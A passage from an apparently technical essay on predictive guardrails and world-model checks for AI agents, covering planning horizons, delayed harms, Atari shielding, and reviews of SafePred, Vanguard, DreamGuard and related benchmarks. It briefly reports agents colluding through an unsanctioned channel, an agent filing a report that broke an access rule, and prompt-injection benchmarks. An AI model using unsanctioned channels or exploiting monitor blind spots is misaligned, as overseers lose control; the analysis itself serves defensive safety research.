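Dantas and colleagues likewise argue that formally verifying agents individually can't capture collusion, failures that spread from one agent to the next, or misplaced trust between agents.

A group of agents can be dangerous even if each agent passes its own safety check. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a harmful shortcut, independently of the others. A check that approves any agent with less than a 1 percent chance of finding it would approve all of them, but the chance that at least one finds it is about 70 percent. If the agents can communicate, one discovery may be enough for all of them to use the shortcut.

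Simulating the whole group is possible in principle, but even if each agent has only two options, 1,200 agents have about 10^361 joint choices in a single step. Sampling can still estimate the average risk with 18,400 rollouts of the group, provided the model includes how the agents influence one another. An operator can easily describe the channels it set up for the agents, but in the July incident they used one that the operator had not sanctioned. A world model built from the intended design would have treated them as 1,200 separate cases.

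## Harms that appear after the check has stopped looking

A check can model every rival and colleague correctly and still miss a harm that occurs after the last simulated step. How far ahead the check must simulate depends on three moments that are easy to confuse. The commitment point is the last step at which somebody could still avoid the harm. The onset is the first step at which the state counts as harmful under the safety specification. The harm becomes visible when somebody can notice it, which may be long after the onset.

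### Commitment, onset and visibility

Suppose the deleted server logs stay recoverable for three days, until new files overwrite them. They contain the only evidence that a payment was fraudulent. The company's monthly review would have found that evidence, and the bank would have reversed the payment if the company had complained within 30 days. Without the logs, nobody complains in time, and an auditor asks about the payment on day 42. The commitment point is day 3, the onset is day 30, when the money is lost for good, and the harm becomes visible on day 42.

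A check that runs on day 0 has to simulate at least 30 days to find this harm. Waiting until day 3, the last day when the logs can be restored, only shortens this to 27 days. A check on day 29 would need to simulate only one day, but by then it would be too late to act on the result. To be useful, a check therefore needs a horizon at least as long as the gap between the commitment point and the onset.

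The gap is wider if the specification covers only harms that people notice. A specification trained on incident reports might label the failed audit as a harm but not the missed deadline at the bank, and the check would then have to simulate 42 days from the start. The rule against destroying the only copy of a record, discussed under premise 2, narrows the gap because it moves the onset of harm to the deletion.

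Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but leads to one whatever the agent does. Their example is a car that hasn't hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. A driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop the car. They assume that every task has a similar limit, with any unavoidable violation happening within H* steps. An agent with a perfect simulator and a horizon of at least H* can then avoid both irrecoverable states and violations.

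This assumption suits their experiments, in which simulated robots mostly had to avoid falling over. They tried rollouts of 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked slightly better. On the server, H* would be weeks, and an operator who didn't know about the bank's deadline couldn't say how many. Thomas and colleagues note that a developer can lengthen the rollout to make sure it covers H*, but that this gives errors more opportunity to compound.

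Late harms are also harder to train against. In their method, the agent receives a penalty, C, at every step after a violation, and later steps count for less. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, C must exceed (1/0.99)^H* − 1, where H* is the number of steps before the harm occurs. That is 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100, and more than 23,000 for 1,000. With a smaller penalty, the agent may prefer the rewards it can collect before the harm occurs.

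According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), many guardrails for language models assess risk at each step of generation without predicting later consequences. In tasks with several steps, they may therefore detect an unsafe outcome only once the system is committed to it.

### A short horizon with a perfect simulator

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, tested short horizons without any model error. They used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, running in an emulator, which is a program that reproduces the original machine. The machine's whole state is 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers, and the games are deterministic once started. A check can run actions in the emulator and get their exact results, so the one-step error and the divergence rate are both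 zero.

The team wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some were general, such as not losing a life, and others applied to one game, such as staying inside the court in Double Dunk. They tested agents from five training methods, including the best-performing methods with publicly available trained agents. Each agent played from 30 different starting states and satisfied a property only if none of the 30 runs violated it.

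Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent and only 4 were satisfied by every agent. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but none satisfied even half of the properties. In most cases, an agent was either safe in all 30 runs or unsafe in all 30.

Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if the agent could still have avoided each violation from a state at most 10 frames earlier, so the commitment point comes no more than 10 frames before the onset. In the shooting game Assault, for example, the player's gun overheats if it fires too often, and the player can prevent this by holding fire one frame beforehand.

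In Bowling, one property requires the player to hit at least one pin. A person would find this easy, but the property isn't shallow, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins.

The team built a bounded-prescience shield to repair the violations. Before each action, the shield simulates what could happen over the next H steps. It allows an action if at least one possible continuation stays safe for all H steps, and picks the allowed action that the agent ranks highest. If no action qualifies, the agent does what it would have done without the shield.

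A horizon of 3 steps repaired every violated property that the team considered simple. The team then tested a horizon of 5 steps on two of the agents. Both satisfied all the shallow properties without retraining, and the shield also repaired some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But one agent still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, as it had without the shield, and the other still violated 21.

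Model error can't explain these failures. Either the violation was unavoidable from the start, or the agent passed its commitment point while at least one path still looked safe for all five steps. Some of the properties may have been nearly impossible to satisfy, such as the one requiring a strike with every throw in Bowling. But hitting a single pin is clearly possible, and a five-step shield can't distinguish a good throw from a bad one while the ball is still rolling.

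A longer horizon would fix this in principle, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. The console allows up to 18 actions at each step, so there are up to 5,832 paths of 3 steps and about 3.6 trillion of 10. For 100 steps, the number of paths has 126 digits. The shield avoids most of this work by following the agent's own choices first and searching for alternatives only when those lead to a violation. This limits the computation for short horizons, but the bowling case would need a horizon of hundreds of frames.

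These agents are old, and newer ones might violate fewer properties. But the shield would have the same limit with any agent that needs correcting, because the limit comes from the delay between cause and harm.

He, León and Belardinelli (2021) also point out in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* that a bounded-prescience shield fails when this delay exceeds its horizon. Since most real environments have no emulator, they replaced the emulator with a learned world model and gave up the formal guarantee. In one test, an agent moved around a randomly generated grid and had to avoid red squares. It entered 33.7 of them per episode without a shield, 4.5 with a learned shield that looked two steps ahead, and none with a shield that used the real game. Entering a red square takes only one step, which is within the learned shield's horizon, so the 4.5 violations must come mainly from the learned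 model and from sampling only 20 rollouts per decision.

All such shields need a fallback for states in which no action passes the check. Brorholt and colleagues allow only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one available, while He and colleagues have the agent act at random. The first fallback is better when the agent still has some chance of avoiding harm, but neither helps once the harm is certain.

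### Short sight and unfaithful rollouts together

With a learned simulator, a short rollout ends before the late harms appear, and a long one may no longer resemble the real future by the time they would. The following example, with invented numbers, shows both problems together.

Suppose every plan in a group causes a harm, and the delay from approval to onset is exponentially distributed with mean m = 50 steps. Half of the harms then occur within 35 steps, and a few take several hundred. Suppose also that a rollout starts out faithful, meaning that it matches the real future in everything relevant to the harm, and stops being faithful at a rate of δ = 0.01 per step. This rate assumes that the model misplaces its full share of probability at every step. Once a rollout stops being faithful, it never shows the real harm.

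The check catches a harm if the onset comes within H steps and before the rollout goes wrong. Two events are therefore in a race, with the harm arriving at a rate of 1/m = 0.02 per step and the break in the rollout at a rate of 0.01. The harm comes first in two thirds of cases, because its rate is two thirds of the total. The chance that at least one of the two events has happened within H steps is 1 − exp(−0.03H). Multiplying these gives the share of harms that the check catches on a faithful rollout:

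(1/(1 + mδ)) · (1 − exp(−H(1/m + δ)))

The check catches 30 percent of the harms at a horizon of H = 20, 63 percent at H = 100, and 67 percent with no limit on the horizon. In the remaining third of cases, the rollout goes wrong before the harm appears, so simulating further can't reveal it.

Comparing this with a perfect simulator, which would catch 33 percent at H = 20 and 86 percent at H = 100, separates the two causes. At H = 20, the perfect simulator catches only three percentage points more, so nearly all the misses are harms that appear after the check ends. At H = 100, it catches 23 points more, and late harms account for the other 14 points of misses. A developer with a 20-step check should therefore lengthen it before improving the model, while a developer with a 100-step check should improve the model first.

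The balance changes with the typical delay and the quality of the model:

| Mean delay, m | Break rate, δ | H = 20 | H = 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 30% | 63% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 33% | 84% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.01 | 4% | 12% | 17% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 4% | 17% | 67% |

The ceiling in the last column depends only on the product of m and δ. If harms take ten times as long to appear, the model has to be ten times as reliable to keep the same ceiling, and the horizon has to be ten times as long to get equally close to it. For a server simulated hour by hour, harms that take an average of six weeks to appear have an m of about 1,000 steps. With δ = 0.01, even an unlimited rollout would catch only about 9 percent of them.

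These figures depend on several assumptions, including an exponential distribution of delays, which makes short checks look more effective because it includes many early harms. If every harm took exactly 50 steps to appear, a 20-step check would catch none and a check of 50 steps or more would catch 61 percent. If every harm took exactly 1,000 steps, the maximum share a check could catch would fall from 9 percent to less than one in 20,000.

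The constant break rate is also an assumption. A rate of 0.01 is probably too high for lasting facts, such as the deletion of the logs, and may be too low for harmful plans, which tend to lead to situations outside the training data. A developer might measure δ = 0.01 on ordinary plans when δ is 0.1 on harmful ones, which would lower the ceiling from 67 to 17 percent.

The illustration also uses a single rollout per plan. If rollouts go wrong at random and independently, a harm 50 steps away would appear in about 61 out of 100 rollouts, and a check would catch it if its threshold for blocking a plan were lower than that. Running more rollouts doesn't help if they all go wrong for the same reason.

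Once approved, the plan runs without further checks. Repeating a short-horizon check as the plan proceeds replaces old predictions with new observations, but it can stop a harm only if the harm's onset falls within that horizon before the commitment point.

### Does a less accurate model call for a shorter horizon?

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with an inaccurate model can get more reward by planning less far ahead, even with unlimited computation. This well-known result seems to indicate how long the horizon should be.

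Planning further ahead with a model learned from little data can lead to overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. An agent that considers only the next reward has one best policy, whatever its model predicts about later states. As it looks further ahead, more policies could turn out best, depending on those predictions. With 10 states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible policies, and for a long enough horizon at least 256 of them could each be best under some model. An agent with little data may choose one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

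Their bound on the lost reward has two parts. The loss from ignoring later rewards shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The loss from model error grows at least as fast as the square of the effective horizon and shrinks with more data. The best horizon is usually between the shortest and longest options, and it lengthens as data accumulate.

To test this, they generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour. They scored it over an effective horizon of 100 steps. On average, the agent did best when it planned less than three steps ahead, and the best planning distance increased slightly with more data. A similar pattern appeared in a larger problem where the model was accurate but the planner could sample only a limited number of rollouts.

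*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adjusts the horizon for each state, shortening it where the model's accumulated error is large. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) finds that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the whole state, as is normal on a server.

These results concern expected reward, and a rare harm has little effect on an average. Suppose one plan in 10,000 causes a loss 100 times as large as the usual reward. Ignoring that loss lowers the agent's average reward by only 1 percent, which it may easily recover through better decisions about everything else. A short horizon also gives distant events almost no weight. If each step counts 40 percent less than the one before, which gives an effective horizon of two and a half steps, a harm 50 steps away counts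 for less than a hundred-billionth of its size. A check that used the best horizon for reward would therefore miss the harms discussed here.

Related theory suggests that short planning is riskiest in these cases. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) examines which properties of an environment limit the loss from short planning when the model is accurate. According to Lefebvre and Durand's description of the bound, the loss is small if actions hardly affect which state comes next, or if all states are about equally valuable. An environment where irreversible harm is possible has neither property, since one action can lead to a state far worse than all the others.

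The overfitting argument does apply to a check in one respect, because unreliable late predictions cause false alarms. To include these in the illustration, suppose that a rollout that has gone wrong shows an imaginary harm at a rate of 0.01 per step, whether or not the plan is harmful. With m = 50 and δ = 0.01 as before, the check blocks these shares of plans:

| Horizon | Harmful plans blocked | Harmless plans blocked |
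|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 32% | 2% |
| 100 steps | 79% | 26% |
| 200 steps | 93% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The check now blocks more harmful plans than before because it blocks some of them for the wrong reason. With no limit on how far ahead it simulates, it blocks every plan, so its verdict can't be used to tell harmful plans from harmless ones.

If one plan in 100 is harmful, extending the horizon from 100 to 200 steps blocks about 14 more harmful plans and about 3,270 more harmless ones per 10,000 plans. That is roughly 230 extra false alarms for each extra harm prevented. An operator might accept this ratio for plans that could bankrupt the company but not for routine disk cleaning, even with the same world model.

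## What tests of predictive guardrails on AI agents have found

Those figures came from invented rates, but several teams have now tested predictive guardrails on agents built on language models. These guardrails forecast the consequences of an agent's proposed action, then warn the agent or block the action. In the tests so far, guardrails that can block actions have usually reduced rule violations. There is much weaker evidence that they do so by predicting late harms.

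### How SafePred works

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues published SafePred, a predictive guardrail for computer-using agents. Before the agent starts, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies. Chen and colleagues add a general policy that every action must be a meaningful step towards the user's goal, to catch actions that look harmless but lead the agent away from that goal.

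When the agent proposes an action, SafePred gives a language model the action, the task, the policies, a text description of the screen, the agent's current plan and up to seven earlier steps. The model then predicts, in words, the next state of the screen, such as a dialog box opening. It also predicts whether the action will help with the rest of the task, create an obstacle, do something irreversible or lead away from the goal.

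SafePred makes a coarse forecast of long-run consequences without simulating the steps in between. It never feeds a prediction back into the model, so its errors can't compound along a rollout, though the forecast can still be wrong.

The same model compares both predictions with the policies and lists any violations. A fixed rule then converts these into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent can't carry out the action. It receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

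In one test, the agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. SafePred predicted that the agent would write the placeholder password "password" into the command, where logs or shared code might later expose it. After SafePred warned it, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the password.

### What SafePred's results show

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. They ran it on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks. Every WASP task contains a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page to give the agent malicious instructions. Some OS-Harm tasks also contain prompt injections, and in the others the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes.

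| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied with policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: complied with policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard compares the agent's actions with written policies but makes no forecast. It achieved most of SafePred's improvement in compliance on WASP and half of it on OS-Harm, so prediction can account for only part of that improvement. SafePred completed many more tasks than HarmonyGuard. It used nearly twice as many tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long.

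WASP provides little evidence about late harms, because Chen and colleagues class all its attacks as short-term risks. They class 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term. These are 22 tasks, each in two versions, chosen because a bad action could, for example, hide a later problem, introduce an invisible security weakness or make human review harder.

The unguarded agent already complied with the policies in 41 of these 44 tasks, or 93.2 percent, so there was little room for improvement. With SafePred, it complied in all 44. A general safety prompt with no forecasting also led to full compliance, but the agent then completed only one task.

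The reported success figures for this subset appear to be wrong. Chen and colleagues say that SafePred completed 35.0 percent of the 44 long-term tasks, and 34.0 percent without breaking a policy. These are the figures for the whole benchmark, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives either percentage. According to their other results, SafePred completed 35 of the 100 tasks, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0 percent.

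The error matters most for the ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Without long-term prediction, SafePred completed 10 of the 44 long-term tasks (22.7 percent), only one fewer than with it. The erroneous 35.0 percent figure makes that difference look much larger. Long-term prediction also raised compliance from 41 tasks to 44, but even if it had no effect, three changed results would all go in the same direction about one time in four.

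The results also call for caution because a language model judged compliance on both benchmarks and task completion on OS-Harm. SafePred's policies came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the guardrail had unusually good information about what would count as a violation. An operator who writes policies for a real server has no such source. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms. For example, the judge can mark an agent down for clearing the logs if a policy forbids it, but the tests don't include an auditor who later needs those logs.

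### Guardrails trained to anticipate harm

SafePred relies mainly on the general knowledge of a large language model. Later guardrails train a smaller model specifically to anticipate danger.

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, describe an agent that sets up a computer for 3D graphics and later plans to install a newer graphics driver to train a model. The update looks routine but would break the earlier setup. They trained an eight-billion-parameter guard model called Vanguard to catch problems like this in two stages. Vanguard first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will happen. It then reads the summary together with the record so far and labels the situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and the agent is blocked only if the label is "unsafe".

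Xiong and colleagues trained their guardrail on 75,180 examples from simulated tasks, with labels written by GPT-5.5. Half of the reward for a summary depended on how well it matched what happened next in the simulation, and the other half on whether it led to good verdicts.

They tested Vanguard on four benchmarks and measured the share of dangerous cases that ended in an unsafe outcome:

| Benchmark | No guardrail | Vanguard |
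|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3% | 6.8% |
| AgentLAB | 28.8% | 8.8% |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2% | 7.5% |

On AgentDojo's harmless tasks, the agent succeeded 68 percent of the time with or without Vanguard. Vanguard produced its largest improvement on LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-use agents recognise risks, including those from delayed consequences, when they plan long tasks.

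The ablations give some evidence that forecasting contributed to this. Xiong and colleagues trained Vanguard from Qwen3-8B, which left 32.3 percent of LPS-Bench cases unsafe when they used it as a guardrail. Training it without the forecasting task reduced this to 21.1 percent, and the full training reduced it to 7.5 percent. Forecasting therefore seems to account for more than half of the gain from training. But they trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

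Another test replaced Vanguard's summaries with summaries of what actually happened next. Averaged over three benchmarks, unsafe outcomes fell only from 7.2 to 5.2 percent, so more accurate forecasts would have prevented few additional harms. A summary can also match most of what happens but omit the detail that determines the verdict. Training Vanguard to match the real continuation, with no reward for useful summaries, doubled unsafe outcomes to 14.5 percent and cut the number of harmless tasks the agent completed by about half.

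*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) uses a small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the task so far and updates it at every step. The network predicts how the agent's proposed action will change this summary, without producing a forecast in words. It then calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the task. Depending on the scores, DreamGuard lets the action through, puts it on hold or blocks it. Each decision takes about 25 milliseconds, whereas SafePred took several seconds in the same tests.

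Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on part of SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over several steps, and tested it on the rest. It flagged 96.3 percent of the unsafe runs and 3.7 percent of the safe ones. The test set appears to have been small, because these rates and those of every other guardrail in the comparison are multiples of 1/27. On three other benchmarks, without retraining, DreamGuard flagged 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs and 10 to 29 percent of safe ones.

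In a live test of 100 cases with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 18.8 to 72.9 percent, while success on harmless tasks fell from 94.2 to 90.4 percent.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead. Its training labels marked danger at most three steps ahead, so many of its alarms must have come earlier than it was trained to give them. This could mean that it detected risky kinds of task without predicting any particular hazard.

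Neither team measured how accuracy changes as guardrails predict further ahead. DreamGuard's lead time shows when an alarm came, but not whether its forecast was right. Xiong and colleagues did test guardrails that were given only part of each task. With Vanguard, unsafe outcomes averaged 28.0 percent when it had the first quarter of the task, 17.5 percent when it had half and 7.2 percent when it had all of it. But a guardrail given more of a task has more evidence as well as less left to predict, so this test can't separate the effects of the two.

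### Advice compared with enforcement

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026) is the most thorough study of these guardrails so far. It separates three questions that a single safety score combines: how the agent uses predictions, whether the predictions are right, and whether the agent's behaviour depends on their content.

To answer the first question, the researchers compared three setups that relied increasingly on prediction. In the first, the agent had no prediction tool. In the second, it could use a world model to predict the result of a proposed action but was free to ignore the prediction. In the third, a gate checked the agent's actions and blocked those that looked too risky, as SafePred does. The predictions also followed SafePred's method.

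The tests covered four agents on two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows with rules about tools and information, and IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks. The table shows a safety score out of 100 for HarnessAudit and the percentage of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety for IS-Bench.

| Agent | HarnessAudit: none | HarnessAudit: optional | HarnessAudit: enforced | IS-Bench: none | IS-Bench: optional | IS-Bench: enforced |
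|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

In the digital workflows, enforcement improved safety for all four agents by 3 to 10 points. Optional advice improved it for two and reduced it for the other two. In the household tasks, enforcement helped only Gemini.

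Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never called the prediction tool in the household tasks, yet it scored 5.5 points lower with optional advice than without the tool, so a bad prediction didn't cause the drop. In HarnessAudit, the study reports three baselines for the Qwen agent without predictions, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's gain of almost 13 points in the household tasks and the gains of 8 to 10 points for Qwen and GLM in the workflows are therefore more convincing than the smaller changes.

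Enforcement used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without prediction in the digital workflows, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. In the workflows, task completion was almost unchanged for Gemini but fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra.

When advice was optional, agents asked for it at least once in 25 to 47 percent of the digital workflows and in at most 16 percent of the household tasks. In the workflows, they nearly always changed their next action after getting advice, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was 0 to 20 percent. According to the study, Qian and colleagues had found a similar problem in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026). Their agents seldom used a world model when they had one and sometimes misread its predictions. Forcing them to simulate did not consistently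 help.

In one recorded case, an agent treated a prediction as permission to act. It had drafted a compliance report and consulted the world model because filing the report would be irreversible. The model predicted no violation because the report contained no personal data. The agent cited this prediction and filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

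The researchers also tested the predictions on their own, using recordings of agents at work. Seven models saw the record up to a certain point and the proposed action, then judged whether the action at a given horizon would be risky. Horizon 1 was the proposed action itself, and horizon 6 was the fifth action after it. The digital workflows had six horizons and the household tasks had three.

After the first horizon, several models identified a much smaller share of risky actions (their recall), while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. They also became worse at naming the policy that an action would violate. The decline was uneven, and some models recovered at later horizons in the household tasks.

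Accuracy can hide a fall in recall because most actions are harmless. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky. A model that catches 8 of them and raises 5 false alarms is right 93 percent of the time. A model that catches only 3 and raises no false alarms has the same accuracy, but it misses 7 risky actions instead of 2.

The study compared two ways of looking ahead. In the direct method, the model judged the later action immediately. In the step-by-step method, it first predicted everything in between, as a rollout does. Neither was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B at horizon 6 in the digital workflows, when the model had the full policies, the step-by-step method had higher accuracy but lower recall. Compounding error therefore can't be the only reason for the decline, because the direct method doesn't reuse its own predictions. (Wang, Gao and colleagues' experiments with text environments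 pointed the same way.)

One of the seven models, Qwen-AgentWorld, was designed to simulate the environments that agents work in. Its recall with the direct method stayed comparatively stable, so specialised training may help.

These results may exaggerate how badly the models predict consequences, because the correct answers come from what the agent did next in the recording. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes a version that contains personal identifiers. To predict the violation from the first step, the model must predict that the agent will leave the identifiers in. If it predicts that the agent will remove them, it will miss the violation, even if it can correctly predict the consequences of publishing them.

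A check on a fixed list of actions avoids this difficulty because the agent's actions are already known. The difficulty remains for an agent that decides as it goes, and it resembles the tenfold rise in error that Lambert and colleagues found when a robot's controller chose its actions from predicted states.

The scoring is also strict about timing. A model that predicts the publication one step too late gets two answers wrong, a miss at horizon 3 and a false alarm at horizon 4. A guardrail that only has to decide whether to intervene could still use that prediction. The study doesn't measure how often models predict a violation anywhere within the next six actions, which would be a fairer test for many uses.

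### Corrupted, reversed and verified predictions

The researchers altered the guardrail's feedback in the digital workflows to test whether safety gains depend on the content of the predictions. In four of the conditions, they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, damaged its key words or filled it with meaningless sentences. For the Qwen agent, unrelated text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but reduced task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Three of the four changes also raised safety and reduced completion for GLM, but reduced both for Gemini.

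These four changes left the guardrail's risk judgement intact, so the gate could still block actions that the world model rated as dangerous. The results suggest that the written explanations mainly helped agents finish their tasks, since an agent blocked without a good explanation lacks guidance on what to do instead. The results don't show that the forecasts were useless.

A fifth condition reversed the judgement as well. The gate now blocked actions that the world model considered safe and allowed those it considered dangerous:

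| Agent | Safety: normal | Safety: reversed | Completion: normal | Completion: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 90.1 | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 87.4 | 77.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 4.7 |

A guardrail whose decisions were deliberately reversed achieved the best safety scores, probably because most actions are harmless and it therefore blocked nearly all of them. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a high safety score is almost no evidence that a guardrail works unless the task completion rate is also high. SafePred and Vanguard pass this test, since SafePred raised task completion and Vanguard left success on AgentDojo unchanged.

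Finally, the researchers replaced the forecast with a trial run. They copied the current state into a sandbox, ran the proposed action there and checked the result against the available safety rules. This removed the prediction error for that step. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion rate rose slightly. Qwen and GLM scored slightly lower on safety than with ordinary predictions, at 84.7 and 73.8, and violations continued later in the tasks.

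The study interprets this as a failure to carry good evidence into later decisions. Another explanation is that a one-step trial can't reveal a harm that depends on later steps, just as a perfect Atari emulator with a five-step horizon couldn't prevent a bad bowling throw. The sandbox's safety rules may also have missed some violations. The scores alone don't show which explanation accounts for more of the remaining harm.

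In one household task, a guardrail reversed its own correct warning. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised the agent to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guardrail rated the risk at 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was central to the task. The strip was still live, and the agent failed both the safety check and the task.

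### How the evidence fits together

The results for blocking are broadly consistent on digital tasks. SafePred raised compliance on both of its benchmarks, Vanguard reduced unsafe outcomes on all four of its own, and the enforced gate in the November study improved safety for every agent in the digital workflows.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. SafePred's gain of almost 43 points on WASP came with GPT-4o, an old agent that often followed malicious instructions, and with policies taken from the benchmark's own paper. The November study used newer agents and found gains of 3 to 10 points, but it isn't a direct replication because it used different benchmarks and scores. Its agents also completed 84 to 90 percent of the workflows without help, while GPT-4o completed only 22 percent of the OS-Harm tasks, so a guardrail had less room to improve task completion in the November study.

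SafePred also did poorly when Lin and colleagues compared it with DreamGuard. On SafetyDrift, it flagged 37.0 percent of unsafe runs and 44.4 percent of safe ones, so the runs it flagged were slightly less likely to be unsafe than the runs it didn't. In their live test, SafePred raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 18.8 to 41.7 percent, but success on harmless tasks fell from 94.2 to 67.3 percent. These results may understate what SafePred can do, because a competing team ran the tests and didn't use the desktop and web tasks that Chen and colleagues designed it for, but they are still evidence against expecting 99 percent compliance on other tasks.

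The best evidence that forecasts themselves prevent harm is the ablation by Xiong and colleagues, in which training without forecasting left almost three times as many LPS-Bench cases unsafe. The corresponding evidence for SafePred is a difference of three tasks in compliance and one in completion. The November study's finding of poor recall applies mostly to general-purpose models, so it may not extend to a model trained like Vanguard. Nobody has published Vanguard's or DreamGuard's recall at each horizon. SafeMCP, another guardrail from 2026, combines look-ahead reasoning with restrictions on the tools an agent can use, so testing the whole system wouldn't show how much the look-ahead contributes.

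All of these benchmarks score what happens during a task or immediately after it. To test a guardrail on a harm like the missing logs, researchers would need to keep a simulated company running for weeks after the agent finishes, with an auditor who might ask for the records. They could then run the same guardrail with and without its forecasts, under the same policies and blocking threshold, and count the harms in each case.

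## Predicting coarser outcomes instead of every step

To judge the plan to clear the server's logs, a check needs to predict whether anyone will still be able to trace a payment, but not every file that will be on the disk in six weeks. If errors build up with every step and detail, a check that predicts less might be more reliable.

A check can leave out detail about time or about states. Abstraction over time replaces many small predictions with a single long-range one, such as the server's condition 50 steps from now. Abstraction over states replaces a full description of each moment with a few facts, such as whether an audit is possible. SafePred did some of both by prompting a language model to describe an action's eventual effect in a few words.

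### Fewer, longer jumps

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and the world model's divergence rate is 0.001 per step. The predicted and real distributions then share at least 0.999^1000, or 37 percent, of their probability at the end, by the overlap bound. The estimated chance of harm can therefore be wrong by up to 63 percentage points. Suppose another model predicts 50 steps at a time, with a divergence rate of 0.01 per jump. It needs 20 jumps, and 0.99^20 is 82 percent, so the largest possible error falls to 18 points.

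The improvement comes entirely from the accuracy of the jumps. A chain of 50 steps, each with an error of 0.001, can misplace at most 1 − 0.999^50 of the probability, or 4.9 percent. If each jump were also wrong by 4.9 percent, the overlap after 20 jumps would again be 37 percent. In the example, the jump model's error is about one-fifth of the chain's worst case.

A distant outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it if differences in the system shrink over time. For example, when a routine trims temporary files, disk use in 50 hours is easier to predict than the ups and downs in between. A model that predicts 50 steps ahead in one jump also learns from real 50-step outcomes, so within a jump it never continues from its own mistaken predictions. But distant outcomes can be hard to predict by any method, and the tests described earlier found no consistent advantage for direct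 over step-by-step prediction.

A jump model must also account for the agent's actions during the jump. If the agent has three possible actions per step, there are about 7 × 10^23 sequences of 50 actions, far too many to learn separately. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore often use options, which are routines such as "delete temporary files until a fifth of the disk is free". Each option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. The model then has to learn only what each option leads to.

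Harm can also occur in the middle of a jump. If a plan exposes a customer database for ten minutes and then closes it, the server looks fine at the end. The model must therefore predict both the final state and whether harm occurs at any point during the jump.

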